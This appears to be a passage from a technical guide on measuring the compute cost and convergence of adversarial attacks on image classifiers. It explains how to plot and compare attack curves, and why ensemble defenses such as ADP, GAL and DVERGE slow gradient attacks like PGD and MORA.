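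There is no contradiction, because A3 stops attacking most of the hard images. At the start of each restart, it drops the images with the lowest margin loss, which are the furthest from being misclassified. It drops none at first, then ten percentage points more at each restart until it reaches 90%, and finally up to 97%. Very few images therefore receive the worst-case number of steps. The dropped images count as robust, so the result is a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but further attack might have caused some of them to be misclassified.

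### What each unit is fair to

The choice of unit can change the answer even for a single picture in the worst case. Here is how AutoAttack compares with PGD at 500 steps:

| Unit | PGD | AutoAttack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps and queries | 500 | 6,900 | 13.8 |
| Forward passes | 500 | 7,800 | 15.6 |
| Backward passes | 500 | 1,900 | 3.8 |
| Forward plus backward passes | 1,000 | 9,700 | 9.7 |

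Iterations are a fair unit for comparing attacks when every attack does the same amount of work in each one. This is true of PGD on cross-entropy, PGD on the margin loss, and APGD on either AutoAttack loss. Each needs one forward and one backward pass per iteration, and the arithmetic on the logits adds almost no computation. Plotting these four against iterations is therefore equivalent to plotting them against passes. The original Carlini-Wagner attack can be included in such a plot only if its iteration count covers the search over penalty weights.

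Counting forward passes suits an attacker who sends pictures to someone else's model and pays for each query. In a white-box evaluation, this count omits the backward passes, which are half the work of PGD. Counting only backward passes treats Square Attack as no work, because it uses no gradients. That count works well enough for comparing gradient attacks that make the same number of forward passes per step.

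Adding forward and backward passes together assumes they take equal compute, which is roughly correct for attacks. In training, a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass because it computes two sets of gradients, one with respect to each layer's inputs and one with respect to its weights. An attack doesn't change the weights, so it needs only the first set. If the code computes the weight gradients anyway, each backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, and the ratio in the last row of the table falls from 9.7 to about 7.7.

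A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication. Counting these operations lets us compare attacks on networks of different sizes, which pass counts can't do. Cinà and colleagues ran one attack on two CIFAR-10 models, using just under 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes on each. It took 4.3 seconds on one and 292.2 seconds on the other. An operation count would show most of a difference in network size, but not how well the hardware runs each network. On a fixed model, an operation count adds little to a pass count.

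GPU time measures the computing time an evaluator actually uses, including time lost to badly written code. In one benchmark, two nearly identical attacks from different libraries, PGD and its older form BIM, each made about 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes per image. PGD took 281.8 seconds and BIM took 692.3. When the benchmark attacked images one at a time instead of in batches, the times were 10.0 and 10.2 seconds. The gap therefore seems to come from how the libraries handle batches, and it doesn't show which attack is better. Times from different hardware aren't comparable.

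### Ensembles and randomized models

Each forward or backward pass through an ensemble of M sub-models takes M passes, one through each sub-model. With eight sub-models of equal size, 500 steps of PGD take 8,000 sub-model passes instead of 1,000, and AutoAttack's worst case rises from 9,700 to 77,600. The ratio between the two attacks is still 9.7, so an evaluator comparing attacks on a fixed ensemble can count passes through the whole ensemble and ignore M.

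The absolute amount of compute does matter when the ensembles differ in size. An attack with 500 steps per picture needs 8/3 times as much compute on eight sub-models as on three, so equal iterations do not mean equal compute. GPU time may grow more slowly than the number of sub-models, M, because a GPU with spare capacity can run several small networks at once.

This count would overstate the computation needed by an attack that used only some of the sub-models at each step. MORA, the attack Yu and colleagues designed for ensembles, gives the sub-models different weights but still runs all of them. It calculates the weights with a simple formula from outputs the forward pass has already produced, so the reweighting adds no passes.

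Randomized models also require more computation, because the attack averages several gradients at every step. With 20 gradients per step, a 100-step run of APGD takes 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes. For these models, Croce and Hein run APGD once on each of its two losses, leave out FAB, and cut Square Attack to 1,000 iterations, each of which averages 20 forward passes.

This version makes 24,000 forward and 4,000 backward passes per picture, almost three times as many as the standard version, even though it has 1,200 steps instead of 6,900. Comparing the two by steps would therefore wrongly suggest that this version needs less computation. One randomized defense took so much computation to attack that Croce and Hein tested it on only 1,000 pictures.

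### Setting a matched budget

Under a matched budget, every attack in a comparison has the same limit on the total number of forward and backward passes per image. The total must include passes used for restarts, target classes, preparatory steps and internal searches. If every attack uses one forward and one backward pass per step, a matched budget means an equal number of iterations.

The comparison must also use the same model, the same images and the same perturbation bound, in both norm and size. For an ensemble, the same model also means the same combining rule, because averaging probabilities and summing logits can give different predictions and gradients from the same sub-models.

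Each attack should be set up for the limit it will face. A result for APGD at 100 steps should come from a run planned for 100 steps, not from the first part of a longer run. The number of restarts should also suit the limit, or the test can be unfair to an attack even when every attack has the same limit. Cinà and colleagues found that one library's APGD did much worse than the original under their limit because it made five random starts by default instead of one, and used up its passes on restarts before it had tried small enough perturbations.

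Tuning is harder to equalise because evaluators usually do it before they start counting computation. Mao and colleagues spent three GPU-days searching for a good sequence of attacks, none of which is included in their figure of 800. Leaving the search out is reasonable if an evaluator finds the sequence once and reuses it on many models, as they did with one version of their attack. For another version, they searched again for each defended model and listed no figure. Yu and colleagues also searched for a sequence before testing their ensembles, and they note that their reported figure excludes the search.

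Choosing a step size after seeing the results is tuning too. Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD at three step sizes, each with and without momentum, and took the best of the six for each model. This gave PGD six attempts to APGD's one, so APGD's wins are more convincing. The cleanest solution is to choose all settings on other models and then keep them fixed. If that isn't possible, the evaluator should give each attack the same number of trial runs and report them.

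Every attack should also stop as soon as it succeeds. This doesn't change robust accuracy, but it lowers the average compute used. If one attack stops early and another always runs to the end, a comparison of GPU time mostly measures that difference.

Some attacks, like A3, give up on hard pictures. This helps only if all the pictures in the test set share one total budget, so that the attack can spend the saved passes on pictures that are closer to breaking. A shared total suits someone who wants the lowest robust accuracy for a given amount of compute. A fixed limit per picture is better for comparing how quickly different losses make progress, because every attack can then use up to the same number of passes on each picture.

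## How to draw and read a convergence curve

A convergence curve plots robust accuracy against the computation an attack has used. It lets a reader see whether one attack was ahead throughout or only at the chosen stopping point, which a single final accuracy number can't show.

### Building the curve

For each image, the evaluator records the first step at which the attack finds an adversarial example. Robust accuracy after k steps is the share of images for which the attack has found none by step k.

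Suppose an evaluator attacks ten images for up to 1,000 steps each. The model misclassifies one of them before the attack begins, so the evaluator records step 0 for that image. The attack breaks seven others at steps 1, 2, 2, 4, 9, 60 and 700, and never breaks the last two. Robust accuracy starts at 90% and falls to 80% after one step, 60% after two, 50% after four, 40% after nine, 30% after 60 and 20% after 700.

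On a model without randomness, the curve cannot rise, because an adversarial example remains valid whatever the attack does in later steps. Accuracy on the attack's current images can rise, since PGD may enter a small misclassified region and then leave it. A published curve that rises anywhere probably shows accuracy on the current images, which overstates robustness. For the original Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no perturbation bound, the step to record is the first at which the image is both misclassified and within ε.

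The evaluator has no first step for the two surviving images and knows only that it would be above 1,000, if it exists. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded first failures under 20-step PGD on small classifiers of clothing pictures. The histogram for one defended model has a spike at the last step, which Durgule attributes to the many images that survived the whole attack, but a reader could easily take them for images that broke at step 20. A convergence curve avoids this confusion because surviving images keep it above zero.

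With early stopping, the area under the curve on a linear axis equals the average number of steps per image. In the example this average is 277.8, of which the two survivors contribute 200. Optimization researchers also use areas to summarise performance over all stopping times, and *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms* (2024) recommends one because it is simple to calculate. But two curves that cross can have the same area, so the area can't replace the plot.

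### The cost axis and restarts

An attack that succeeds on an image usually does so within a few steps, but a few images need hundreds. Yu and colleagues plotted their ensemble curves on a linear axis from 0 to 6,000 steps, where the first 100 take up less than 2% of the width. A logarithmic axis gives equal width to steps 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000.

A logarithmic step axis also makes speed easy to see. If one attack always needs five times as many steps as another, its curve has the same shape and lies a fixed distance to the right. A curve that loses one point with every doubling of the steps is a straight line on a logarithmic axis but soon looks flat on an ordinary one. But the logarithmic axis shrinks the second half of a 1,000-step run to a tenth of the width. It also has no place for step 0, so the accuracy before the attack has to go in the margin or the caption.

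Restarts belong on the same axis, one after another. For example, with five runs of 100 steps, an image that breaks at step 7 of the third run gets the value 207. The curve often flattens towards the end of one run and drops again just after the next one starts, because the new starting points let the attack break a few more images.

Some evaluators instead overlay the five runs and plot the best result at each step number. The same image then gets the value 7, and the point at step 20 represents up to 100 steps across the five runs, which can make an attack look five times faster than it is.

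A restart gives an attack another chance to succeed, but the evaluator has to count the failed runs before it. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, which describes how a platform for comparing optimization algorithms measures performance, give the expected cost as

expected steps = (steps in a successful run) + (1 − p)/p × (steps in a failed run)

where p is the chance that a run succeeds. Suppose an attack breaks a certain image in 20 steps from one starting point in five, and otherwise runs to its limit of 100. On average it needs 20 + 4 × 100 = 420 steps. If the evaluator cuts every run off at 25 steps, the average is 20 + 4 × 25 = 120. An attack that always breaks the image in 200 steps is faster than the first version and slower than the second, although the update rule is the same in both.

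Hansen and colleagues estimate p by pooling runs on different versions of a problem, assuming the versions are about equally hard. Images aren't equally hard to attack, because some have no adversarial example within the bound, so p is zero for them. To apply the formula to images, an evaluator should estimate p separately for each one from repeated runs.

### Why the loss is a poor substitute

Many papers plot the average loss instead of robust accuracy, or plot both. The loss shows whether the optimization is making progress, but it can rise a lot without any more images being misclassified.

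The average loss can rise sharply without the attack breaking any more images. For example, one image might already be broken, with a cross-entropy of 0.8, while another is unbroken, with 0.2. If further iterations raise the loss on the broken image to 8 and leave the other unchanged, the average loss goes from 0.5 to 4.1 while robust accuracy stays at 50%. DLR also keeps rising after a break, because the attack goes on lowering the true class's score. An image can also break with little change in loss. When the logits change from (5, 4.9, 1, 0) to (5, 5.1, 1, 0), with the true class first, the image breaks, but cross-entropy only rises from 0.66 to 0.76.

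Durgule's warning against judging robustness by the loss is sound, but the comparison of two defended models doesn't support it, because the losses and accuracies come from attacks with different values of ε. The models' average losses after 20 steps were nearly equal at ε = 0.1 (0.388 and 0.440), while their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. At ε = 0.1, their robust accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, about as close as their losses would suggest.

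### Two readings of the same curves

Here are invented robust accuracies, in percent, for two attacks on the same model. Assume that each attack first reaches a given accuracy at the earliest step listed for that accuracy.

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 55 | 52 | 50 | 49 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Attack B | 88 | 85 | 78 | 70 | 60 | 52 | 48 | 45 | 42 | 40 |

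A fixed-budget reading compares the attacks at a chosen number of steps to see which curve is lower. A is ahead by 15 points at 10 steps, but B is ahead by eight at 1,000. The curves cross between steps 50 and 100, so an evaluator who tests only at 50 steps will recommend a different attack from one who tests only at 100.

A fixed-target reading picks a robust accuracy and asks how many steps each attack needs to reach it. This gives a speed ratio, but a different one for each target:

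| Target | Steps for A | Steps for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2 | 10 | A is 5 times faster |
| 60% | 5 | 20 | A is 4 times faster |
| 52% | 20 | 50 | A is 2.5 times faster |
| 48% | 200 | 100 | B is 2 times faster |
| 45% | not reached | 200 | no ratio |

"A is five times faster than B" is therefore an incomplete claim without "at reaching 70%". At 45% the ratio is undefined because A had not reached that level after 1,000 steps. One could say that B is more than five times faster at reaching 45%, but that figure depends on how long the evaluator ran A. If A had still not reached 45% after 10,000 steps, the figure would be "more than 50 times".

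Speed ratios are also unreliable where a curve is nearly flat. A needs 100 steps to reach 49% and 200 to reach 48%. On a test set of 1,000 images, that difference is ten images, so a little random variation in the starting points could halve or double A's apparent speed.

Hansen and colleagues prefer to fix a target function value and count the evaluations needed to reach it. We can't say in general how much harder it is to reach a function value half as large, whereas "ten times fewer evaluations" means the same thing on every problem. Their objection to comparing function values applies fully to loss curves but less to robust accuracy curves, where each image already has a natural target (a wrong label) and the height is a share of images, which is easy to interpret. A robust accuracy curve turned upside down is also one of the plots that Hansen and colleagues use, which shows the share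 of problems solved within a given number of evaluations, with unsolved problems kept in the total. They note that this plot can be read in either direction.

The benchmarking tool in *IOHprofiler* (2018) reports both readings side by side. Someone who wants to know how far a published robustness number may be off needs the fixed-budget reading at the number of steps its authors used. Someone claiming that one attack converges faster than another needs the fixed-target reading.

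### Comparing speed image by image

Neither reading shows how fast the two attacks are on the same image, because the first 30% of images that A breaks may not be the first 30% that B breaks. Dolan and Moré's *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* proposes a plot based on comparisons within each problem. For each problem, it divides a program's time by the best time of any program in the comparison. A program's performance profile is the share of problems on which this ratio is at most τ, plotted against τ.

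Suppose attacks C and D need these numbers of steps on five images:

| Image | Steps for C | Steps for D | C's ratio | D's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 80 | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | never | 300 | none | 1 |

At τ = 1, the profile shows the share of images that each attack breaks fastest, which is 60% for C and 40% for D. C's profile rises to 80% at τ = 2 and stays there because C never breaks image 5. D's profile reaches 80% at τ = 3 and 100% at τ = 4. The left end of the profile shows which attack is fastest most often, and the right end shows which one breaks the most images. The profile counts failures in the total, whereas an average of C's solving times would have to leave out image 5 or make up a time for it.

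In one of Dolan and Moré's tests, on problems from optimal control and parameter estimation, the best program depended on the criterion, which a single ranking would have hidden. LOQO was fastest on about 61% of the problems, MINOS was the most efficient for solving 75% of them, and SNOPT solved more than 90% when allowed up to about 40 times as long as the fastest program took.

*Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026) still counts performance profiles among the most widely used tools in the field. Their main weakness is that each attack's ratios depend on the other attacks in the comparison. If we add attack E, which breaks images 1, 2 and 3 in one step each and never breaks the other two, C now wins on no images, while D still wins on 40%. The order of C and D at τ = 1 has reversed, although neither attack has changed. Wurth, Stegherr and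 colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing*, criticise existing comparison methods for conclusions that change when someone adds or removes an algorithm.

In their companion paper on the COCO platform, Hansen and colleagues prefer the plain curve for the same reason, which is that readers can compare them across publications. They add that a profile doesn't show the scale. A ratio of 3 could mean 6 steps against 2 or 600 against 200.

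In robustness tests, an image that no attack breaks has no best time, so it counts as a failure for every attack. If half the images survive every attack in the comparison, no profile can rise above 50%. Leaving those images out would let the profiles rise as high as 100%, but the number of images counted would then change whenever a new attack broke one of the excluded images.

### Attacks that plan for their budget

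A point in the middle of a curve shows what the attack would achieve with that many steps only if its early steps don't depend on the planned total. This is true of PGD with a fixed step size, where the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run are identical to a 100-step run from the same starting point. It isn't true of APGD, which schedules its step-size cuts based on the total number of iterations.

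Croce and Hein measured the effect on four defended models, two for handwritten digits and two for CIFAR-10, using 1,000 test images. They ran APGD on the cross-entropy loss with separate budgets of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 steps. For comparison, they ran PGD with the same momentum for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100.

With a larger budget, APGD's loss rose more slowly and ended higher. PGD levelled off at a lower loss, whatever its step size. Very small steps delayed this but didn't improve the results. At every budget, APGD reached a higher loss than PGD did in the same number of steps.

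The results for robust accuracy are slightly less clear. Croce and Hein write in the text that APGD always had the lower robust accuracy, but in the caption that it almost always did. If the caption is right, in at least one case a higher loss did not mean more misclassified images. They repeated the experiment against PGD without momentum and found much the same pattern.

A 100-step APGD run is still taking its largest steps at step 10, so its loss at that point understates what APGD can achieve with a 10-step budget. Its loss at step 100 is a fair measure of a 100-step budget. A plot that shows only one long APGD run beside PGD will therefore make APGD look slower at the start than it would be with a shorter budget.

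Other attacks can have the same problem. PGD depends on its budget if the user sets the step size based on the number of steps. Square Attack shrinks its squares on a schedule, and the version in AutoAttack uses the schedule for 10,000 queries but stops after 5,000.

In *Anytime Benchmarking of Budget-Dependent Algorithms with the COCO Platform*, Tušar, Hansen and Brockhoff (2017) propose running the algorithm several times with increasing budgets and joining pieces of the resulting curves. For APGD, the curve up to step 25 would come from the 25-step run, steps 26 to 50 from the 50-step run, and so on. They tried this on a search algorithm whose population size depends on its budget, and the versions with small budgets converged faster at the start.

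Running an attack separately at every budget from 1 to 1,000 steps would take 500,500 steps per image. Tušar and colleagues recommend spacing the budgets evenly on a logarithmic scale. With ten budgets for every tenfold increase, this would take at most 4,859 steps. The six budgets that Croce and Hein chose add up to 1,775 steps, less than twice as many as the longest run alone.

The joined curve can mislead when it shows robust accuracy. If the 25-step run breaks an image that the 1,000-step run misses, the curve still counts that image as broken at 1,000 steps. The safest version plots one dot per run, showing that run's robust accuracy at its final step.

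### What a published curve has to state

The caption or the text should state the number of restarts, whether the axis counts steps per run or in total, and whether all the results come from the same attack. Durgule's loss curves and failure times come from a single run of 20 steps per image, but the robust accuracies come from three runs, or up to 60 steps per image.

When a curve covers several attacks in sequence, each attack looks more useful if it runs first. In the earlier example, two attacks break 40 and 45 of 100 pictures, 33 of them the same. The stronger attack adds only 12 pictures if it runs second, and the weaker one only 7, but the curve ends at the same height either way. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* builds its longest sequence by adding the best remaining attack each time, so the small drops at the end don't mean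 that the last attacks are weak on their own.

Readers also need to know how many images the curve covers, and whether these include images the model got wrong before the attack. One of Durgule's models classified 86.02% of unchanged images correctly and 72.98% under attack. Among only the images it got right before the attack, its accuracy under attack would be about 84.8%. Both measures are legitimate, but they shouldn't share a plot, because the first curve would start at 86% and the second at 100%.

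If the evaluator tried several settings, the curve should show all of them or only one chosen beforehand. Taking the lowest of seven PGD curves at each step produces the curve of an attack that nobody could run without already knowing the results. Hansen and colleagues built a similar composite with hindsight, combining the best result for each problem and target from a 2009 competition. This artificial algorithm was two to three times faster than the best real algorithm at each point of the plot.

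Finally, a curve should show how much the results vary with the random seed, which sets the attack's starting points. The average over five seeds shows what to expect from one run. Taking the lowest value over five seeds amounts to running an attack with five restarts, so that value should be plotted at five times the compute of one run. Seeds also affect model training, and that variation can be larger or smaller than the attack's. Durgule repeated the experiments with three seeds but reports only one robust accuracy per model, so readers can't tell whether the 2.28-point gap between the two defended models at ε = 0.1 would persist after retraining.

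## Why ensemble defenses slow gradient attacks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools other networks trained on the same images, which researchers call transfer. Combining several ordinary networks therefore adds little protection. Ensemble defenses try to prevent transfer between their sub-models. The training they use for this and the rule that combines the sub-models' outputs both change the gradients that a white-box attack follows.

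### How the defenses make sub-models differ

ADP, short for adaptive diversity promoting, makes the sub-models disagree about the wrong classes. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, wanted every sub-model to keep ranking the true class first, so their measure of diversity ignores that class. For each training picture, they scale each sub-model's probabilities for the wrong classes to a vector of length 1 and calculate V, the volume that these vectors span. V is 1 if the vectors are all at right angles and 0 if two of them are identical. Training minimises

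Σ (cross-entropy of each sub-model) − a · H − b · log V²

where a and b are constants and H is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is higher when they spread more evenly over the classes. Pang and colleagues proved that the entropy term is necessary. Without it, the best solution gives the true class a probability of 1 in every sub-model, exactly as in ordinary training.

With three sub-models and ten classes, the ideal solution splits the nine wrong classes into three groups, one for each sub-model. For a picture of a dog, each sub-model might give 0.7 to dog. The first would give 0.1 each to car, frog and ship, the second to plane, truck and cat, and the third to bird, deer and horse. Each wrong class gets probability from only one sub-model, which should make it harder for a single change to the picture to push all three towards the same error. ADP encourages this split through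 the sub-models' outputs on training pictures and doesn't directly constrain their gradients.

GAL (gradient alignment loss) does constrain them. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, reason that if two sub-models' loss gradients point the same way, a change that raises one loss will probably raise the other. They measure alignment by the cosine of the angle between the gradients g_i and g_j, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. To the average cross-entropy they add half of

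GAL = log Σ exp( cos(g_i, g_j) )

where the sum runs over all pairs of sub-models. This is a smooth substitute for the highest cosine of any pair. ReLU, the usual activation function, sets many entries of the gradient to zero, which makes GAL hard to train, so they replaced it with a version whose slope is never zero.

For two sub-models, the ideal cosine between gradients is −1, but larger ensembles can't come close to that. If N gradients have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine c, their sum has squared length N + N(N − 1)c. A squared length can't be negative, so c is at least −1/(N − 1). For eight sub-models the limit is −1/7, which is little better than the cosine of 0 between perpendicular gradients.

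Kariyappa and Qureshi designed GAL against attackers who cannot see the model and so train their own copy, craft attacks on it, and rely on those attacks transferring to the original. Against one such attack at ε = 0.03, accuracy rose from 10.2% for an ordinary ensemble of five sub-models to 50.0% with GAL, while accuracy on unchanged images fell from 88.9% to 84.0%. They ran no white-box attacks on the ensemble. White-box attacks don't need transfer, so these results are little evidence of how well GAL would resist them.

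GAL also compares gradients only at and near the training pictures, and two gradients that are at right angles there may line up a few steps away. *TRS* (2021) therefore penalises both the similarity of the gradients and the roughness of the loss, averaging the penalty over all pairs of sub-models. According to *LOTOS* (2024), a later paper on ensemble training, the reasoning is that misaligned gradients aren't enough, and each gradient must also change more slowly with the picture. Smoothness should help a gradient attack in one respect, though, because each gradient stays useful over a longer step.

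*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trains each sub-model on pictures made to fool the others. It starts with two training pictures, say a ship and a dog. PGD changes the ship picture, within a bound, until it produces almost the same response as the dog picture in one hidden layer of sub-model A. The result still looks like a ship, but A will probably classify it as a dog. The other sub-models then take a training step on this picture with the label "ship". Every sub-model takes its turn as A, and DVERGE picks the hidden layer at random for each pass through the training data.

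Adversarial training would instead train A on the pictures that fool A, which forces it to stop relying on fragile patterns. These patterns predict the label well but change completely when someone alters the picture slightly. Under DVERGE, a sub-model can keep using fragile patterns if the others use different ones. That keeps accuracy on ordinary pictures high but leaves every sub-model easy to fool on its own. Yang and colleagues say that DVERGE relies on adversarial training for defense against white-box attacks.

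In ensembles of three sub-models attacked with 50-step PGD at ε = 0.03, only 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one DVERGE sub-model also fooled another. The share was 60% to 70% for ADP and above 80% between two of the three GAL sub-models. All these defenses aim to reduce transfer between sub-models, and DVERGE comes much closer to that goal than the other two. The GAL result also suggests that the angle between gradients near the original image poorly predicts where 50 steps of PGD will end up.

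### Three ways to combine the outputs

Write z_m for the logits of sub-model m and M for the number of sub-models. The ensemble predicts the class c with the highest score, and the three common combining rules calculate that score as follows:

- Averaged probabilities: (1/M) Σ softmax(z_m)_c
- Majority vote: (1/M) Σ v_m,c, where v_m,c is 1 if sub-model m ranks class c first and 0 otherwise
- Summed logits: (1/M) Σ z_m,c

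Dividing the summed logits by M doesn't affect the prediction. The designers of all four defenses reported robustness with averaged probabilities.

The same three sub-models can together give the right answer under one rule and the wrong answer under another. The table has two classes, and each sub-model's true-class margin is the true class's logit minus the other class's logit, so it is negative when that sub-model errs.

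| True-class margins | Averaged probability of the true class | Votes for the true class | Average logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10, 2, 2 | 0.587 (right) | 2 of 3 (right) | −2 (wrong) |
| −10, 1, 1 | 0.487 (wrong) | 2 of 3 (right) | −2.7 (wrong) |
| 10, −1, −1 | 0.513 (right) | 1 of 3 (wrong) | 2.7 (right) |

Under summed logits, one sub-model can outweigh any number of others if its margin is large enough. Averaging probabilities limits this, because no sub-model can contribute more than 1, and voting counts every sub-model equally. An attacker therefore doesn't always need to fool a majority. Yu and colleagues found that in ensembles of eight, fooling three sub-models was usually enough under averaged probabilities, and two under summed logits.

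Voting also has no useful gradient. A slight change to the image usually changes no votes, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined where a vote flips. The attacker has to replace the vote with a smooth function. Yu and colleagues divide each sub-model's logits by 0.1 before applying softmax, which pushes the probabilities close to 0 or 1.

### When sub-model gradients cancel

With two classes and summed logits, the gradient of the ensemble's margin points in the same direction as the average of the sub-models' margin gradients. If the M gradients have equal length and are at right angles, their average is only 1/√M times as long as each of them and makes a wide angle with every one. With eight such sub-models, a small ℓ2 step against the average gradient lowers each sub-model's margin only about 35% as much as a step of the same length aimed at that sub-model alone.

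Yu and colleagues describe the averaged gradient as "small or inaccurate", but for PGD only the inaccuracy is a problem, unless the values are too small for the computer to store. PGD's sign step depends on the gradient's direction and ignores its size.

Suppose a picture has three colour values, and the loss gradients of two sub-models are (5, 1, 1) and (−4, 1, 1). Their sum is (1, 2, 2), so a sign step raises all three values. To a first approximation, raising each by one unit increases the first sub-model's loss by 7 and lowers the second's by 2. If the first sub-model's gradient on the first colour value then falls from 5 to 3, the sum there becomes −1, and the next step moves that value back even though neither sub-model's gradient has changed sign. Small changes like this matter most where the contributions nearly cancel, and they can send PGD into the two-point loops that Doldo and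 colleagues found on single models.

Part of the slowdown is real robustness. When an ensemble sums its sub-models' logits, the averaged gradient is the direction in which the ensemble's margin falls fastest, so no other weighting of the sub-models can reduce the margin more over a very short step. Another weighting can help only over longer distances, by leading the search to a point where the gradients agree or where one sub-model's margin falls far enough to outweigh the rest.

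*Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proposes a rating for how misaligned sub-model gradients are, reports that it correlates with robustness to attack, and concludes that ensembles with misaligned gradients are harder to fool. But a correlation with accuracy under attack can't show whether misalignment makes adversarial examples rarer or only slower to find.

### How averaged probabilities hide confident sub-models

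Averaging probabilities can make an ensemble look robust even if its sub-models' gradients don't conflict at all. Take two sub-models and two classes, with true-class margins k₁ = 20 and k₂ = 1. With two classes, a sub-model with margin k gives the true class a probability of

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k))

The first sub-model's probability is about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ and the second's is 0.731, so the average is 0.866. Let K be the ensemble's margin, its score for the true class minus its score for the other. Its derivative with respect to each sub-model's margin is

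∂K/∂k_m = p_m · (1 − p_m)

This is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the first sub-model and 0.197 for the second, so the second has about 95 million times the weight of the first in the ensemble's gradient.

A sign step can make up for a gradient that is small overall, as on a single model with large logits, but it can't correct the ratio between the two sub-models' contributions to the gradient. The first sub-model determines the step's direction only for colour values where its gradient is more than 95 million times as large as the second's. In 32-bit arithmetic, the first sub-model usually has no effect, because adding a number 95 million times smaller leaves the larger one unchanged.

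Yet the ensemble is hard to fool without lowering the first sub-model's margin. The ensemble errs when the true-class probabilities p₁ and p₂ sum to less than 1, which for two classes happens exactly when the margins k₁ and k₂ sum to less than 0. If k₁ stays at 20, k₂ has to fall from 1 to below −20. In a larger ensemble, fooling one sub-model may not be enough. If two sub-models have margins of 20 and a third has a margin of 1, completely fooling the third still leaves the true class with an average probability of about two thirds.

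Suppose that in the two-model example the perturbation bound lets PGD lower k₂ to −8 but no further. The average probability is then 0.5002, so the ensemble is still barely correct. The second sub-model's derivative has shrunk to about 0.0003, but it is still more than 160,000 times the first's, so PGD keeps trying to lower k₂ even though the bound prevents it. A different perturbation within the bound might have brought the margins to 5 and −7, which would fool the ensemble. PGD is unlikely to find it because k₁ has had almost no influence on the direction of its steps.

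An attack that neglects one of the ensemble's sub-models can still converge, and its loss curve would be flat and look finished. Yang and colleagues gave PGD 50 steps and five random starts on each image, and concluded that this was enough for the attack to converge. That may well be true, but convergence doesn't show that the attack took every sub-model into account.

Switching to another loss in the comparison doesn't fix this. Cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR are all computed from the ensemble's combined output, so by the chain rule the gradient reaching each sub-model still passes through that sub-model's own softmax. In the two-class example, changing from cross-entropy to the margin loss multiplies both sub-models' contributions by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 95 million to one. DLR needs more than two classes, but it has the same weakness. It is unaffected by the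 scale of the ensemble's output, but that doesn't correct for the scale of one sub-model's logits, which causes the problem.

Summing the logits fixes this problem because the derivative is then ½ for each sub-model, however confident it is. With two sub-models and two classes, the ensemble errs exactly when k₁ + k₂ is below 0, whether it sums logits or averages probabilities. The two versions are therefore equally robust, but standard attacks will tend to make the one that averages probabilities look stronger. With more classes or more sub-models, their predictions can differ, as the earlier table shows, though adversarial examples made for the summed logits may still fool the version that averages probabilities.

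Softened votes make the problem worse. Dividing the margins by 0.1 raises them to 200 and 10. The derivative is then about 0.0005 for the less confident sub-model and about 10⁻⁸⁶ for the confident one, which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point.

Yu and colleagues looked for these effects in an ADP ensemble of three sub-models. They took the images that had survived ten steps of PGD and plotted how the loss changed along PGD's direction. The surface was flatter with averaged probabilities and with voting than with summed logits. This fits the explanation, since only the combining rule changed. It also suggests that an evaluator can separate the two mechanisms on any ensemble by attacking the same sub-models under summed logits, where saturated probabilities no longer matter but the sub-model gradients are as diverse as before.

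### How MORA reweighs the sub-models

MORA, the model-reweighing attack, keeps PGD's sign steps but changes the loss. It gives each sub-model a weight λ_m based on ∂K/∂k_m, the effect that a change in that sub-model's margin has on the ensemble's margin. A sub-model that already errs gets a weight of 0. For averaged probabilities and votes, Yu and colleagues calculate the other weights as

λ_m = s_r · (1 + s_y − s_r) / (τM), with s = softmax(z_m / τ)

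where y is the true class and r is the leading wrong class. The constant τ is a temperature, and a higher one makes the probabilities in s more even.

With τ = 1, the weights in the two-model example are exactly the derivatives calculated above, 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 0.197. Weights like these would just reproduce the ensemble's own gradient as long as both sub-models are right. What changes the attack is the temperature:

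| Temperature τ | Weight at margin 20 | Weight at margin 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000002 | 0.197 | 95 million |
| 5 | 0.0035 | 0.050 | 14 |
| 10 | 0.0105 | 0.025 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 1.01 |

Yu and colleagues use a temperature of 5 for averaged probabilities and 10 for votes. At a temperature of 5, the confident sub-model has a fourteenth of the other's weight, instead of practically none. At 100, the weights are almost equal, so the attack comes close to summing the logits of every sub-model that still classifies the input correctly.

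The weights at temperature 5 are derivatives for a different ensemble, one whose logits are all five times smaller. With more than two classes, the derivative also depends on how the margin shrinks. The formula is exact if the leading wrong logit rises and the others stay fixed. If the true logit falls instead, the expression is s_y · (1 − s_y + s_r) / (τM). For a sub-model with logits 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the first case gives 0.204/M and the second gives 0.220/M, a difference that would hardly change an attack. The gap can be several times larger when many wrong classes have similar logits. The weights are therefore best used as a rule of thumb for dividing effort among the sub-models.

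MORA then combines the weighted logits with the ensemble's own output z_E in a single loss:

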